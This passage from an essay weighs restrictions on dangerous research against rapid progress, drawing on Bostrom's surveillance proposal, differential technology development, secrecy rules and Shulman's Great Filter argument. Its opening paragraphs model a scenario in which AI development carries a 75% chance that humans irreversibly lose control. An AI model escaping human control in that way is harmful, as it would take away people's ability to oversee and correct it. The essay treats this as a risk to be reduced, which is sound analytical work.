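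In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of it. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk, but can allow only 12 months of delay before a rival might catch up. To meet the cap, safety research must make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety and each halving took 2.9 months, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as that, no policy could both meet the cap and keep the delay within 12 months.

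Gan also examines a policy in which the company first works only on safety and then develops AI at the original pace. At the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps both promises, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The results depend heavily on that unknown number, and someone choosing how long to withhold a germ's design would have to make a similar guess.

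The physicist David Deutsch defends rapid, open inquiry more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve. Since they can't foresee every danger, they need to be able to create new knowledge quickly when something unexpected goes wrong. A society that restricts inquiry to avoid known dangers may be unable to do this.

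This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and leave most research open. It is less persuasive for the germ, because a solution that is possible in principle may arrive too late. Defenders would have to develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, while an attacker might need only one release.

### Building the defence first

Restriction and rapid progress are compatible if people slow down only the dangerous technologies. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for delaying technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Sandbrink, Sandberg and their co-authors developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which recommends giving priority to three kinds of technology: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend people against it, and less dangerous substitutes that provide the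 same benefits.

The order of discovery matters even if people will eventually invent everything. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a complete defence in twenty, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year between. The total chance of catastrophe is about 9.6%. If a restriction delays the dangerous technology by three years and extra funding brings the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks from ten years to three and the chance falls to about 3%. Shortening the gap answers the growth objection because people spend less time exposed to the danger.

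Putting protective technologies first may be easier to justify politically than a restriction alone. Funding air filters, for example, requires no secrecy and does not take away anyone's freedom to publish. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that doing this for several years could be quite valuable if AI that transforms society might arrive soon.

Bostrom argues that delaying dangerous technologies works only if people can tell something about a technology's effects before it is invented. He also notes that one invention often brings others with it. For example, a faster way to design vaccines might also make it easier to design the viruses they protect against. Governments could still fund outbreak monitoring, which is mostly protective, and refuse to fund a method of making pathogens more lethal. But they couldn't apply this policy to a technology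 whose dangers nobody can foresee. Bostrom adds that the policy can't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

### Watching everyone

For that worst case, Bostrom claims that general protection would require real-time worldwide surveillance. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, as in his thought experiment, and the method had leaked, punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be both destructive and impossible to deter, which comes to more than 8,000 people worldwide. The only way left to protect cities would be to catch each attacker while they were still preparing.

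Bostrom describes a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings as they arrive. An officer reviews anything suspicious and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. A single country without it could shelter an attacker, so strong global governance would have to ensure that every country took part.

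Bostrom argues that governments may need to build a surveillance system before they know what it is for. A laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, but an effective system would take years to build. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

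Bostrom concedes that the risks of such a surveillance system are serious. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. People who knew that everything they said was on record might become cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show an alternative. Even an unused system would make it easier for a future ruler to take total control. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

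Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis. But he claims only that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance, not that surveillance would be desirable overall.

Hanson's reply that strong governance may have unfamiliar harms as well as unfamiliar benefits is especially relevant here. According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, Toby Ord describes a "world in chains" in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. That would itself be an existential catastrophe. If the regime also stopped people from leaving the solar system, surveillance meant to get humanity past the Great Filter might be the filter.

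The protection is also doubtful for practical reasons. Suppose 8,000 people try to use a technology that destroys civilisation if even one of them succeeds. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the system must miss no more than about one attacker in 76,000. It must also leave innocent people alone. If it wrongly flagged each person only once in a thousand years, it would produce about 22,000 false alarms a day worldwide.

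Universal surveillance therefore fails the conditions at present. Nobody has identified a danger that only surveillance could prevent, and milder measures, such as screening DNA orders and monitoring dangerous laboratories, are still incomplete. If someone discovered an easy way to destroy cities, the case for surveillance would become much stronger, and Bostrom could be right that it would be too late to start. Waiting carries that risk, but I think it does not outweigh the risk of building a tool for permanent tyranny against a danger that may never appear.

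### Tiny probabilities and powerful secret-keepers

A person who cares about all future generations can justify almost any restriction by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Bostrom has estimated that an existential catastrophe could prevent at least $10^{16}$ future lives. If an official thinks a chemistry textbook has one chance in 100 million of leading to such a catastrophe, banning it would seem to save 100 million lives on average, more than the textbook could plausibly save through ordinary use.

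But the same reasoning can justify publishing the textbook. It might have a two in 100 million chance of helping a student invent a defence that prevents the catastrophe. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 million from a chance of two in 100 million, so the calculation doesn't help decide whether to publish.

Anyone who claims that publication adds materially to the danger should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen: who could use the information, what they are missing without it, and why existing defences would fail. Experts can check such an explanation even if they can't give the harm an exact probability. The design for the germ would pass this test, unlike the textbook. The Great Filter can't replace this explanation, because we can't tell from the silent sky which technology is dangerous.

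This standard would miss a physics experiment that destroyed the planet without warning, but so would any rule that let physicists explore something new.

Secrecy also gives power to the people who keep the secret. They can use it for military or commercial advantage, and they can hide their own mistakes. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 strengthened this power by making all information about designing and making nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials declassify it. The staff of *The Progressive* published the workings of the hydrogen bomb to challenge this kind of power.

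A safer rule would require officials to justify secrecy again at fixed intervals. Some reviewers should come from outside the organisation that benefits from the secrecy, and they should have enough access to check its claims. If officials miss the deadline for a software flaw, the details can be published automatically. Automatic publication could be disastrous for a dangerous germ, so people who did not make the original decision should make a new one at the deadline.

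It is hard to judge how often secret-keepers deserve trust. As Bostrom points out, completely successful attempts to suppress scientific information might never appear in the public record. Historians may therefore underestimate both how often secrecy works and how often people have abused it.

### If other civilisations took the same precautions

The Great Filter raises a stranger objection to any precaution. *Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) begins with a story used by the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was always in Aleppo.

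Shulman compares this to a filter that nearly every civilisation fails to pass. If most civilisations adopt some precaution and nearly all still fail, that precaution cannot reliably work. If we have thought of a precaution, that is evidence that many others did too. Knowing about the Great Filter can't be enough to save us, since other civilisations probably worked out the same argument.

The limit on a precaution's success is

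$$P(\text{survival given the precaution}) \le \frac{P(\text{survival})}{P(\text{precaution})}$$

Suppose that one civilisation in a million survives and half of all civilisations adopt the precaution. Even if every survivor adopted it, only two in a million adopters would survive. For a precaution to work 10% of the time, no more than one civilisation in 100,000 could adopt it.

Withholding dangerous research is probably not that rare among civilisations. Szilard proposed it within weeks of hearing about fission, and any civilisation whose scientists can recognise a danger might think of it too. A strong future filter would therefore be evidence that secrecy usually fails, perhaps because of leaks or rediscovery. A civilisation would need something unusual to escape the filter, such as a lucky discovery that made a particular defence possible.

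*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, an online post, proposes choosing a strategy at random to avoid doing what other civilisations did. But if only one strategy in a million works, a random choice has a one in a million chance of finding it. The post notes that the silence could be explained by every civilisation choosing at random, and suggests randomising whether to randomise. That might make a civilisation's behaviour more unusual, but it would not make its strategy any better at stopping a pathogen.

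Shulman's argument also depends on how strong the future filter is. If one civilisation in ten survives and half adopt the precaution, up to a fifth of those that adopt it could survive. If the whole filter is behind us, we cannot infer anything about whether our precautions will work from the failure of other civilisations at earlier stages. A pathogen could also kill billions of people without being the filter, in which case evidence about vaccines, leaks and laboratories is a better guide than the absence of signs of alien civilisations.

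The Great Filter argument does not favour publishing everything either. Open publication is probably common among civilisations too, so a strong future filter would be just as much evidence that openness fails. Shulman also acknowledges that a precaution could double a civilisation's chance of survival and still leave it almost certain to fail. Our choice matters most if we have a reasonable chance of surviving, and in that case we should judge a restriction by how it would affect the particular danger we face.
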